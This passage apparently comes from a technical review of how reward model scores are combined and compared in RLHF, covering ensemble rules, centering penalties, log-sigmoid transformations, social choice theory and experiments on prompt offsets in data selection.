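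Comparing responses by their mean score requires the models to share a unit. Multiplying model 2's original scores by 4 gives 0.0 and 2.0, and the means become 1.0 and 1.5, so the second response now ranks first. Model 1 scores the first response 1.0 higher and model 2 scores the second 0.5 higher, so multiplying model 2's scores by any factor above 2 reverses the result. No rescaling could reverse it if both models scored the same response higher.

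Offsets can make the combined score depend on only one model. If we subtract 100 from one model's scores, its score is always the minimum. With three models, if we raise one model's scores by 100 and lower another's by 100, the third model's score is always the median. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, another common way to penalize disagreement, has the same weakness. For two models, the result equals the minimum if the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of models.

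### Ensembles and the centering penalty

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out this problem for reward model ensembles. If the models have different prompt offsets, they write, medians and minimums are meaningless. Their remedy is the penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores that *RewardUQ* also uses:

η · (r(x, y_chosen) + r(x, y_rejected))², with η = 0.01.

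With the midpoint of the pair at zero, model 1's scores in the example would become 0.5 and −0.5, and model 2's would become −0.25 and 0.25. The minimum then favors the first response, by −0.25 to −0.5, whatever offsets the models started with. (On prompts outside the training data, the models have to generalize this zero.)

Centering gives the minimum a definite value, but which response wins still depends on the choice of zero. If every model gave response 2 a score of zero, response 1 would have a minimum of −0.5 and lose. If response 1 were the zero instead, response 2 would have a minimum of −1.0 and lose. The response set to zero is hard to beat because the other response must score above it in every model. Centering on the midpoint avoids that bias but favors whichever response has the largest lead in any single model. If four models prefer one response by 1 point and a fifth prefers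 the other by 1.5, the minimum selects the response that the fifth prefers, even though the rule is meant to guard against one model's mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues exempt models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, because those labels already fix a zero point for the scores.

The experiments used five T5 language models at each of three sizes, pretrained from scratch with only the random seed changed. For each task, every pretrained model was fine-tuned five times into a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds were then compared with ensembles of five that shared one pretrained model. Within a task and size, all 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data, but two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different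 candidates out of 16 more than half the time.

The table gives win rates against the starting policy for the largest reward models, as judged by a still larger reward model. The system chose the best of 64 responses on the summarization task and the best of 32 on the helpfulness task. The ensembles shown are those whose members have different pretraining seeds.

| Rule | Summarization | Helpfulness |
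|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although the conservative rules did slightly better on summarization with the smallest models. All the preference-trained models used the centering penalty, so these results don't show how badly the minimum or median would do without it. The mean has the advantage of not depending on how well the penalty worked, but it still depends on the members' units. Those units should be similar because all the members learned from the same kind of comparisons through the same logistic formula, but an overconfident member has larger gaps between its scores and therefore more influence.

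Ensembles reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. On summarization with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's average score by 1.33 points for policies trained against single models and by 0.47 for those trained against the mean of a varied ensemble. All the models in an ensemble shared some errors, which no choice of zero or unit can fix. After training on helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality.

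In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) add the same penalty to an ensemble used to choose which pairs of responses to send to a judge, so that the spread of its scores reflects real uncertainty. One of the selection rules they test picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities. If the members' offsets differed widely, every pair would look maximally uncertain, and the rule would provide no basis for choosing between them.

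The same condition applies to policies trained on pessimistic rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) suggests ensemble variance as one way to estimate uncertainty, and notes that the estimate is useful only if it tracks the models' actual epistemic uncertainty.

### Weighted sums of attributes

When the models measure different attributes, the usual method is a weighted sum, such as

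w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_harm.

When comparing responses to one prompt, the offsets cancel as they do in a mean. The weight w sets how many points of harmlessness make up for one point of helpfulness. If helpfulness has weight w = 0.5 and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, one point of either makes up for one point of the other. If all the harmlessness scores are doubled, w has to rise to 2/3 to keep the same trade-off. A reader therefore learns little from "we weighted helpfulness at 0.5" without knowing which models produced the scores.

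The logistic formula can make a one-point difference in score correspond to the same preference odds in both models. It doesn't determine how much a point of helpfulness should count against a point of safety, because a 90 percent preference for the more helpful response need not matter as much as a 90 percent preference for the safer one.

The spread of a reward's scores also affects its influence on a weighted sum. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, notes that high-variance rewards can dominate the sum even when the intended weights give other rewards a substantial share. If helpfulness scores vary eight times as much as harmlessness scores among the candidate responses, then with equal weights, the helpfulness scores will determine most choices.

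### The centered log-sigmoid transformation

A weighted sum also lets a very high score on one attribute compensate for a poor score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) examines how to transform the scores before adding them, to get responses that are good on every attribute.

The derivation starts with the probability that a response is good, P(good | x, y). A policy that samples only good responses would give each response a probability proportional to π_0(y | x) · P(good | x, y), where π_0 is the starting policy. Raising the second factor to the power 1/β makes the strength of this filter adjustable. As with ordinary rewards, training on a utility u with a KL penalty of weight β gives a policy proportional to π_0(y | x) · e^(u(x,y)/β), so the two policies match if u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y).

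If a reward model is trained on labels that mark single responses as good or bad, P(good | x, y) is σ(r) and the right utility is log σ(r). Applying the same formula to Bradley-Terry scores fails because the result of any nonlinear transformation depends on the scores' unknown offset.

| Scores | Gap after taking log σ | Odds of the first response under the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.3 to 1 |
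| 0.0 and −2.0 | 1.43 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 8.0 and 6.0 | 0.002 | 1.002 to 1 |

These three pairs of scores represent the same preferences, and without the transformation all three would give odds of 7.4 to 1.

Wang and colleagues solve this by defining a good response as one that a judge would prefer to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), so the utility is

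u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Both scores contain the same offset, which cancels before the nonlinear step. The unit does not cancel, and the formula treats points as log-odds, so the transformed scores are meaningful in the single-shift and prompt-offsets cases but not under a common rescaling.

The transformation reduces the reward for improving already good responses. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Training on raw scores with β equal to 1 multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10. Training on transformed scores multiplies those odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

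Adding the transformed scores for several attributes acts as a logical AND. Each transformed score is the logarithm of the probability of being good on one attribute, so if the judgments are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of being good on all of them.

In their example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both attributes, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their summed raw scores are equal because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9 and 0.818 × 99), so training on that sum doesn't favor either. The transformed sum favors the balanced response, whose probability of being good on both attributes is 0.81, about 1.8 times the other's 0.446.

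Independence here means that, for a given prompt and response, the verdict on helpfulness carries no information about the verdict on harmlessness. Without this or a similar assumption, we can't determine from separate reward models how often both verdicts are favorable. In the example, the assumption doesn't change which response ranks higher, because two probabilities of 0.9 imply a joint probability between 0.8 and 0.9, while the other response's must lie between 0.44 and 0.45. When the responses are closer, the ranking can depend on the assumption. Under independence, a response with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 has a joint probability of 0.49 and ranks above one with 0.5 and 0.95, which has 0.475. But if no judge rejects the first response on both attributes, its joint probability is only 0.4 and it ranks below the second.

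The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a small reward model for each attribute. The harmlessness reference was a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". For the helpfulness reference, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and trained a model to predict the 85th percentile of their scores. On each attribute separately, policies trained on transformed scores had higher win rates than those trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting policy, with either a larger reward model or a prompted language model as the judge. The policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

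Wang and colleagues tested the combination by counting a response as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both attributes. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of up to 191 responses. The advantage appeared even close to the starting policy, where there is little overoptimization to prevent, so they attribute it there mainly to the AND effect. A win requires doing well on both attributes, which is also what the transformation is designed to achieve. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness might rate the weighted sum more favorably.

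They also tried the two halves of the method separately on helpfulness. Centering alone changed nothing, as expected, because an offset doesn't affect the best policy. Taking log σ without centering did worse than using raw scores. This result fits the argument about offsets but doesn't test it cleanly, because zero might also have been too high or too low a reference on most prompts.

### Comparability in social choice theory

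Welfare economists face the same problem when they combine the utilities of different people. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Kenneth Arrow's theory of collective choice by asking which rules for combining utilities become possible when different kinds of comparison between people are meaningful. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) traces this approach to Stevens and the representational theory of measurement. The table follows the classification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, with u_i as the utility of person i.

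| What is comparable between people | Admissible changes | Rules that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, and each utility is only ordinal | a separate increasing function for each person | none |
| nothing, but each utility has an interval scale | a_i·u_i + b_i | none |
| gains and losses | a·u_i + b_i | sum |
| levels | the same increasing function for everybody | minimum |
| gains, losses and levels | a·u_i + b | sum, minimum |
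| all of these, and the zero | a·u_i | also sums of u_i^k, with k between 0 and 1 |

A rule counts as possible if it satisfies Arrow's conditions. It must rank the options consistently for any set of utilities, respect unanimous preferences, and not let any one person dictate the result. Its ranking of any two options must also depend only on people's utilities for those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

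An ensemble whose members share the logistic unit but each have their own offset belongs in the third row, which allows the sum but not the minimum. If a centering penalty succeeds, the ensemble moves to the fifth row. Helpfulness and harmlessness models with no agreed exchange rate belong in the second row.

*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) describes how the comparisons that can be made between people's utilities limit the rules for combining them. If only gains and losses are comparable, the rule must be a weighted sum, and treating everybody alike makes the weights equal. Equal treatment suits people better than attributes, since a developer need not give helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight. If only levels are comparable, the rule must judge each option by a single person's utility. If the rule must also treat people alike and give the worse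 off at least as much weight as the better off, it uses the minimum utility.

Even the fifth row rules out a natural kind of caution, in which the rule becomes more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Roberts shows that if utilities of 10 and 10 are exactly as good as 8 and 14, they must also be as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18, because a change of zero and unit turns one comparison into another. Wang and colleagues' sum allows this caution because it holds both the reference and the logistic unit fixed. Under their sum, a response that falls 1 point short of the reference on the first attribute must exceed it by 2.6 points on the second to be as good as a response that equals the reference on both. No lead on the second attribute can offset a shortfall of 2 points.

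### Using other responses to set the scale

In the second row, people's gains have no common unit. One could try to create a unit by comparing each person's gain with that person's other gains, but this requires at least three options, so it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Some training methods still create a unit this way.

*GDPO* (2026) is a reinforcement learning method for several rewards. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, standardizes each reward separately within the group, and then adds the standardized rewards. Standardizing removes each reward model's offset and unit. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts the method partly because it stops the reward with the largest scale from dominating.

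The drawback is that the other responses in the group can change which of two responses scores higher. With only the two responses from the first table, each model contributes +1 to one and −1 to the other, and the two responses tie. The following table adds a third response in two ways.

| Third response's scores (model 1, model 2) | Model 1's normalized gap | Model 2's normalized gap | Ahead of the other |
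|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −5.0 | 2.45 for response 1 | 0.20 for response 2 | response 1 |
| −9.0, 0.25 | 0.20 for response 1 | 2.45 for response 2 | response 2 |

An extreme score from one model stretches that model's standard deviation and shrinks its say over the other two responses.

Adding ranks instead of scores has a similar effect. Under this voting rule, called the Borda count, each model's highest-scoring response gets the most points, the next gets one point fewer, and so on. The rule uses only the order of each model's scores, so their offsets and units don't affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 15 voters and four options in which option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter then rearranges the ballot while still ranking x above z, and x wins by 52 to 51.

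A third solution is to measure scores from a fixed reference response. The Nash welfare function, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) sets beside the sum and the minimum, multiplies together each party's gain over a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Here the models are the parties and the reference response is the disagreement point. If the reference scores 0 in model 1 and −1 in model 2, the products for the two responses in the first table are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Multiplying model 2's scores by 4 changes the products to 8 and 6, so the first response still wins, although the same change reversed the ranking by mean. The rule makes sense only for responses that beat the reference in every model, because two shortfalls would also multiply to a positive number.

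*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* gives a general account of such choices.

The 2026 paper treats utilities as comparable when they can all be expressed in a common unit. According to the paper, the most widely studied ways of aggregating utilities differ because they implicitly choose different units.

### Reward models for different people

Each reward model can represent a different group of people. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group's comparisons and combine the rewards by their sum, product or minimum. In their example, half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. A single model fitted to everybody's comparisons scores the three options equally, and so does the sum, which is 1 for each. The minimum and the product are both highest for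 B, the compromise.

That result depends on where each group's zero is set. If we add 1 to the second group's rewards, the minimums for A, B and C become 1, 1/2 and 0, and the products become 1, 3/4 and 0. Both rules now select A, the second group's least favorite option. The original numbers set each group's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. This is a sensible convention, but comparisons within each group can't show that the two groups' worst options are equally bad.

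In practice the choice of rule may matter less than the theory suggests. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used reward models for individual participants to choose among candidate statements, and compared the mean, minimum and product of their scores. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the statements chosen by the mean did better for the least satisfied participant than those chosen by the minimum, even though the minimum rule is meant to favor that participant.

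Morreau and Weymark object to a different part of the theory, its reliance on the utility numbers alone. Suppose two people have utilities of 40 and 70 under one policy and 50 and 50 under another. A planner prefers the first policy for its larger total, but gives priority to the worse off when anyone falls below 25. If everyone's welfare really halves, the utilities become 20 and 35 against 25 and 25, and the planner switches to the second policy. Measured in a unit half the size, these utilities are again 40 and 70 against 50 and 50. A rule based only on the numbers must then choose the first policy, although the planner's reason for switching still applies.

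They solve this by letting the rule depend on the scale as well as the numbers, so the threshold of 25 becomes 50 when the unit halves. The reference score in Wang and colleagues' transformation already behaves this way when a prompt's offset changes, because it shifts with the scores of all the other responses.

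## Thresholds and selection across prompts

Developers who build a training set from reward scores usually keep either every response that scores above a threshold or a fixed fraction of the whole pool, such as the top 30 percent. Both rules apply a single cutoff to responses from different prompts, so prompt offsets can change which responses are kept.

In the four-score table, A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.0 on prompt 1, and A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.5 on prompt 2. A threshold of 1.2 keeps two responses, A's on prompt 1 and B's on prompt 2. Adding 2 to both scores on prompt 2 raises them to 2.5 and 3.5, and the same threshold then keeps three responses. A filter that keeps the top two responses across both prompts selects the same two after that shift, but if we add 3 instead of 2, it selects both responses to prompt 2. Best-of-N sampling picks A's response to prompt 1 and B's response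 to prompt 2 in all three cases.

The comparisons do rule out some results. Whatever the offsets, a filter that keeps two of the four responses can only keep both from prompt 1, both from prompt 2, or the better one from each, which is three of the six possible pairs. It can never keep B's response to prompt 1 and discard A's. The offsets determine how many responses the filter keeps from each prompt, and those are always the prompt's highest-ranked responses.

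| Rule | Cases in which the comparisons settle what it keeps |
|---|---|
| The best response to each prompt | all five |
| The top half of the responses to each prompt | all five |
| Every response at least 1 point above a reference response to the same prompt | single shift, prompt offsets |
| The top 30 percent of the pool | single shift |
| Every response above 1.2 | none |

A fixed threshold fails even if every score shifts by the same amount. For example, adding 10 to every score can let everything through. The developer can correct for this by raising the threshold by 10, but no single threshold can correct for shifts that differ from prompt to prompt.

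### Measuring the quality of a selection

*Poolwise* proposes a way to measure whether real offsets harm selection. The evaluator needs a pool of responses to many prompts, each with a reward score and a quality label that does not come from the reward model. The evaluator keeps the highest-scoring 30 percent of the pool and reports the average label of those responses, then reports accuracy within prompts separately.

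The main pool has 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses, with four responses per prompt. One annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30 percent leaves 454 responses. Their average rating is 2.83 if they are chosen at random and 3.73 if they are the highest rated.

The researchers tested six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings of single responses. Selecting by raw score produced sets with average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, which is 41 to 56 percent of the way from the average under random selection to the average when sorting by the ratings themselves.

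To explain the remaining gap, the researchers calculated the best possible selection that kept a model's order within each prompt. Selecting the right number of responses from each prompt would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Also correcting the order within prompts would have added only another 0.035 to 0.055. Part of the larger gain is unattainable because the calculation treats a single annotator's noisy rating as the truth. Still, most of the possible improvement for this pool lies in the part of the scores that comparisons leave undetermined.

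### Subtracting prompt means

An obvious remedy is to remove the offsets. For each HelpSteer prompt, the researchers generated twelve reference responses with two small language models, averaged the reward scores of those responses, and subtracted that average from the scores of the four candidates. This cancels any prompt offset and leaves the order within each prompt unchanged.

If the offsets were only noise, this subtraction should have improved the selection. It made the selection worse for all six models.

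| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating, raw scores | Change after subtraction | Share of kept set replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-8B | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
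| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

The change in average rating equals the share of responses replaced times the difference in average rating between the new responses and the ones they replaced. For the first model, the subtraction replaced half the responses. The new ones averaged 2.65 and the old ones 3.31, so the overall average fell by 0.33 points. Selection by that model's raw scores had beaten random selection by 0.45 points, so the subtraction removed about three quarters of its advantage.

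These results do not show that arbitrary offsets help selection, because subtracting a reference average removes both the offset and the model's estimate of how well typical responses answer the prompt. An excellent response to an easy prompt gets a centered score near zero because the references are also good, and a poor response gets a similar score when the references are also poor. HelpSteer's annotators rated responses to some prompts higher than responses to others. After the subtraction, prompts in the top third by candidate ratings lost 29 to 102 places in the kept set, depending on the model, and prompts in the bottom third gained 28 to 91. The loss from subtraction shows that the prompt-level part of the raw scores, offset and estimate together, held more signal than noise for selection.

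The researchers also tuned how much of the reference average to subtract, from none to all of it, using half of the prompts for tuning and the other half for testing. In eleven of twelve cases the best amount was none. Predicting the rating with a separate fitted weight for the reference average did not clearly beat the raw scores either.

The result held in most of the other tests. One test used eight summaries of each of 500 news articles, judged by how much of the important content they covered. Subtraction lowered the quality of the selected summaries for five of six models, though one of the five drops could be due to chance. It also lowered the quality of the selection for all six models on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether responses obey explicit instructions. On half of the IFEval prompts, all six candidate responses passed or all six failed, so only the choice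 among prompts could affect quality there. Two closed language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated the HelpSteer responses directly, and subtraction made their selections worse by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

The size of the loss depends on the references. Using only the six references from one of the two generators increased the loss for every model by 0.03 to 0.09 points. The references were also two to three times as long as the HelpSteer responses. No set of references isolates a pure prompt offset, so these figures measure the loss from particular subtractions.

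Subtraction may still make sense for other purposes. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn an offset and subtract it before policy optimization. Policy optimization compares responses only with other responses to the same prompt, so an offset that is exactly the same for every response to a prompt has no effect on the best policy. Data filtering, however, requires choosing which prompts to keep.

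A better-rated selection also does not necessarily produce a better language model. In a preliminary test, *Poolwise* filtered a training pool by raw scores and by centered scores, and the two selections shared only about 46 percent of their responses. It then fine-tuned a small language model on each selection with DPO and detected no difference between the results. But the test could easily have missed a real benefit, because neither fine-tuned model clearly beat its starting model, and the language models used as judges often changed their verdict when the order of the two responses was swapped.

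### Training the prompt means

The subtraction experiment changes finished scores. A second experiment changes what the reward model learns about prompts. It relies on a way of splitting the squared error when a network learns to predict ratings. Suppose a prompt has n responses with scores r_i and ratings h_i, and let e_i = r_i − h_i be the error on each. Then

(1/n) Σ e_i² = (1/n) Σ (e_i − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²,

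where a bar marks the average over the prompt's responses. The first term on the right depends only on differences within the prompt, so an offset cannot affect it. The last term penalizes any gap between the average score and the average rating. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 3 and scores of 3.0 and 2.0, the first term is 0 and the last is 1, and adding 1 to both scores removes the whole error.

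The researchers trained three versions of the same network. The first used the full formula, with the correct average rating for each prompt. The second used average ratings shuffled among the prompts. The third dropped the last term, which left the offsets as free as in Bradley-Terry training. All three used the same starting points and the same 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, with four rated responses each. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds at two network sizes, then selected 30 percent of the responses to 1,123 new prompts.

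| Parameters | Prompt averages in training | Average rating of kept set | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

The networks trained without prompt averages ranked responses within prompts most accurately, but the responses they selected had lower ratings than those selected by the networks with correct averages. At the larger size, correct averages raised the ratings of the selected responses from 39 to 52 percent of the way between random choice and sorting by the ratings. The advantage over both alternatives appeared with every seed. The differences in accuracy are under a percentage point, so they are weak evidence that learning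 the averages harms the ranking. Still, a developer who chose a network by accuracy within prompts would have chosen the wrong one for this filter.

The shuffled version rules out the simpler explanation that any target for the averages helps by keeping the scores in a common range. A network cannot predict shuffled averages from the prompts, so it minimizes its error by predicting the same average for every prompt. Training on them pulls the offsets together but provides no information about which prompts have better responses, and selection did not improve consistently.

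A similar experiment with 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 included ordinary Bradley-Terry training. At the larger size, the network with correct averages selected a better set from the 378-prompt pool than the Bradley-Terry network did, by 0.18 points. When each network instead picked the best of four responses to every prompt, the difference was 0.016 points, which could easily be chance.

### What other evaluations measure

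Most reward model benchmarks would miss such a difference, because they compare responses to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared training on ratings with training on comparisons, using the same prompts and responses. The better of the two rating-trained models scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best model trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. These similar scores don't establish which model would be better at filtering a pool of responses to different prompts.

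The opposite mistake is to check scores against human ratings over the whole pool and then use them to compare responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings' correlation with reference labels was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-rated response to each prompt achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over random choice.

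The variance explains the gap. Differences between prompts account for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. The part of the overall correlation that comes from within prompts is therefore about

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06,

and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. Coarse ratings made things worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67 percent of the time. When Landesberg had it compare responses directly, on 7,000 pairs, the share of the possible improvement rose from 21 to 61 percent.

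Overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to performance in best-of-N sampling, and accuracy within prompts is a poor guide to pooled selection. It is less clear how much this distinction matters when choosing among released models. *Poolwise* compared nine scorers and found that choosing by the quality of the pooled selection instead of accuracy within prompts gained 0.04 rating points on new prompts. The gain vanished without the 57 prompts on which all four responses had the same rating. Such prompts don't count toward accuracy within prompts, but a pooled filter must still keep or reject their responses.

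### How much scores vary between prompts

The share of variance that lies between prompts roughly measures how strongly a model separates prompts. On HelpSteer, this share was between 45 and 65 percent for all eighteen released scorers in *Poolwise*, compared with 26 percent for the human ratings. Much of this difference may come from noise in the ratings, which adds variance within prompts and so lowers the human share. Correcting for this noise gives a human share of 32 to 55 percent, depending on how reliable the annotators are assumed to be.

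Noise cannot explain the difference on HelpSteer2, where the six main models had shares between 34 and 64 percent and the estimate for human ratings was −1 percent. The estimate can fall slightly below zero because it subtracts the variation expected by chance. Annotators gave about the same average rating on every prompt, but the reward models scored responses to some prompts well above responses to others.

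This result may reflect the annotators as much as the models. HelpSteer2's annotators saw both responses to a prompt together, which may have led them to rate one against the other instead of against an outside standard. HelpSteer's annotators rated responses independently. The two datasets also differ in their annotators and in the systems that wrote the responses, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

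Training on ratings reduces the models' shares. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter networks trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, the average share on HelpSteer2 was 33 percent for those that learned to predict ratings and 54 percent for those trained with Bradley-Terry. On HelpSteer, the averages were 45 and 71 percent.

A large share may reflect real differences in quality, so it is not necessarily a fault. A better test is whether a model gives high scores to the prompts whose responses people rate highly. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58. Some of that correlation comes from the model scoring individual responses well, so the researchers also compared the scores of half of a prompt's responses with the human ratings of the other half, which gave correlations of 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.38,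 so on this pool the models' scores were fairly close to human ratings at predicting which prompts had good responses.

On a collection of Reddit posts, with votes in place of ratings, the same check gave correlations between 0.00 and 0.09, compared with 0.54 for the votes themselves. Votes partly reflect how many people saw a post, which a reward model has no information about. But the differences in score between posts would still give a developer almost no help in finding highly voted replies.

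### Why undetermined offsets can carry information

Comparison data do not favor one set of prompt offsets over another, but three models trained on comparisons produced offsets good enough that removing them made results worse.

Both facts can hold because the offsets come from generalization. Many functions fit the comparisons equally well, and the pretrained network, the optimizer and the mix of prompts determine which one training produces. As in the earlier example of correct answers, a network can apply what it has learned on other prompts to a new one, and whether that works depends on how similar the prompts are. Shelf heights measured from the local floor can be compared correctly across two buildings if both stand on level ground, but the survey contains no information about the ground.

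Hasanaliyev and colleagues, whose predictors estimated a language model's average reward from the prompt alone, offer two guesses about how a common level might arise. Reward models typically train on many prompts with few responses to each, which may favor a single scale because a single scale makes it easier to generalize across prompts. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give prompts a shared point on the scale. No one has tested either guess directly yet. The predictors' success also varied widely across types of prompt. With one reward model, they explained 51 to 61 percent of the variance among coding prompts but, for most of the language models, almost none among mathematics prompts.

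An offset can be predictable without being useful, as it would be if a model subtracted a point for every hundred words of prompt. *Poolwise* rescored every HelpSteer response after replacing its prompt with the same short generic instruction. Scores for responses to the same original prompt still clustered together, perhaps because the responses share a topic and style. But the correlation between average scores and average human ratings across prompts fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Average scores evidently tracked which prompts had good responses only when the models were given the real prompts, so clustering alone is poor evidence that the offsets are useful.

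The claim that a released model's top 30 percent has an average rating of 3.27 is a definite claim about one particular set of numbers, like a ratio in degrees Fahrenheit, and anyone can test it against labels. But it doesn't follow from the model's good fit to its comparisons, because another model with the same fit could make a different selection. Retraining alone can change the selection. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the five 1.7-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry networks differed only in their random seed, and their selections had average ratings from 2.97 to 3.11. The range for the five trained with correct averages was 3.20 to 3.26. Some of that variation comes from how the networks rank responses within prompts, which also varied more among the Bradley-Terry networks.

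A good result on one pool doesn't guarantee a good result on another. On HelpSteer, subtracting the average score of a prompt's other responses lowered the correlation between scores and ratings for all six models. On HelpSteer2, where people saw no difference between prompts, the same subtraction raised the correlation slightly for four of the six models, but the average rating of the selected set didn't rise for any of them. A developer who wants to filter a new pool therefore needs at least a small sample of labels from that pool.

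### Moving a threshold to new data

A fixed threshold requires stronger assumptions about the offsets than a fixed fraction does, because the general level of the scores must also stay the same from one pool to the next. *Poolwise* set a threshold for each model that kept 30 percent of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. These thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models and 32 to 33 percent for the sixth, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

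If HelpSteer2's responses are better, a sound threshold should keep more of them, but how many more depends on which of the six models scores them. The number of responses that pass barely rises with one model and nearly doubles with another. Since all six models scored the same responses, at most one of these results can be right for a given standard of quality, and we can't tell which from the scores.

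Ratings of the kept responses give a partial check. On the HelpSteer half used to set the threshold, between 0.4 and 3.1 percent of the kept responses had a helpfulness rating below 2. On HelpSteer2, the share was between 3.4 and 8.5 percent. For four of the models, the increase was under five percentage points, which may be acceptable for a training set, but the relative increase can still be large. With one of ArmoRM's two thresholds, the share was 0.4 percent on HelpSteer and 4.5 percent on HelpSteer2, about ten times as high.

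Small changes in a prompt can also move a response across a threshold. When the researchers reworded prompts without changing the task, the main models' scores for the same response shifted by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. A shift of this size hardly matters for a response well above the threshold, but a filter that keeps 30 percent of a pool has many responses near the threshold.

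### A model trained on users' reactions

Training on judgments of single responses is one way to get more comparable scores. *WildReward* takes these judgments from ordinary conversations between users and chatbots. If a user replies "You didn't answer my question", that is evidence about the previous response, even though nobody compared it with another.

Such evidence is scarce. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, 82 percent expressed no clear opinion, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. The researchers used a language model to sort messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They relabeled some neutral messages as positive when the user had shown approval nearby in the same conversation, and corrected the labels in 572 cases where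 a user had complained about a justified refusal. Discarding the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 responses, labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

The reward model learns from these labels by ordinal regression. For each response, it estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the response's score is 1 plus their sum. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. Adding an offset to a prompt's scores would make these probabilities fit the labels worse, so this loss penalizes the offset, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss.

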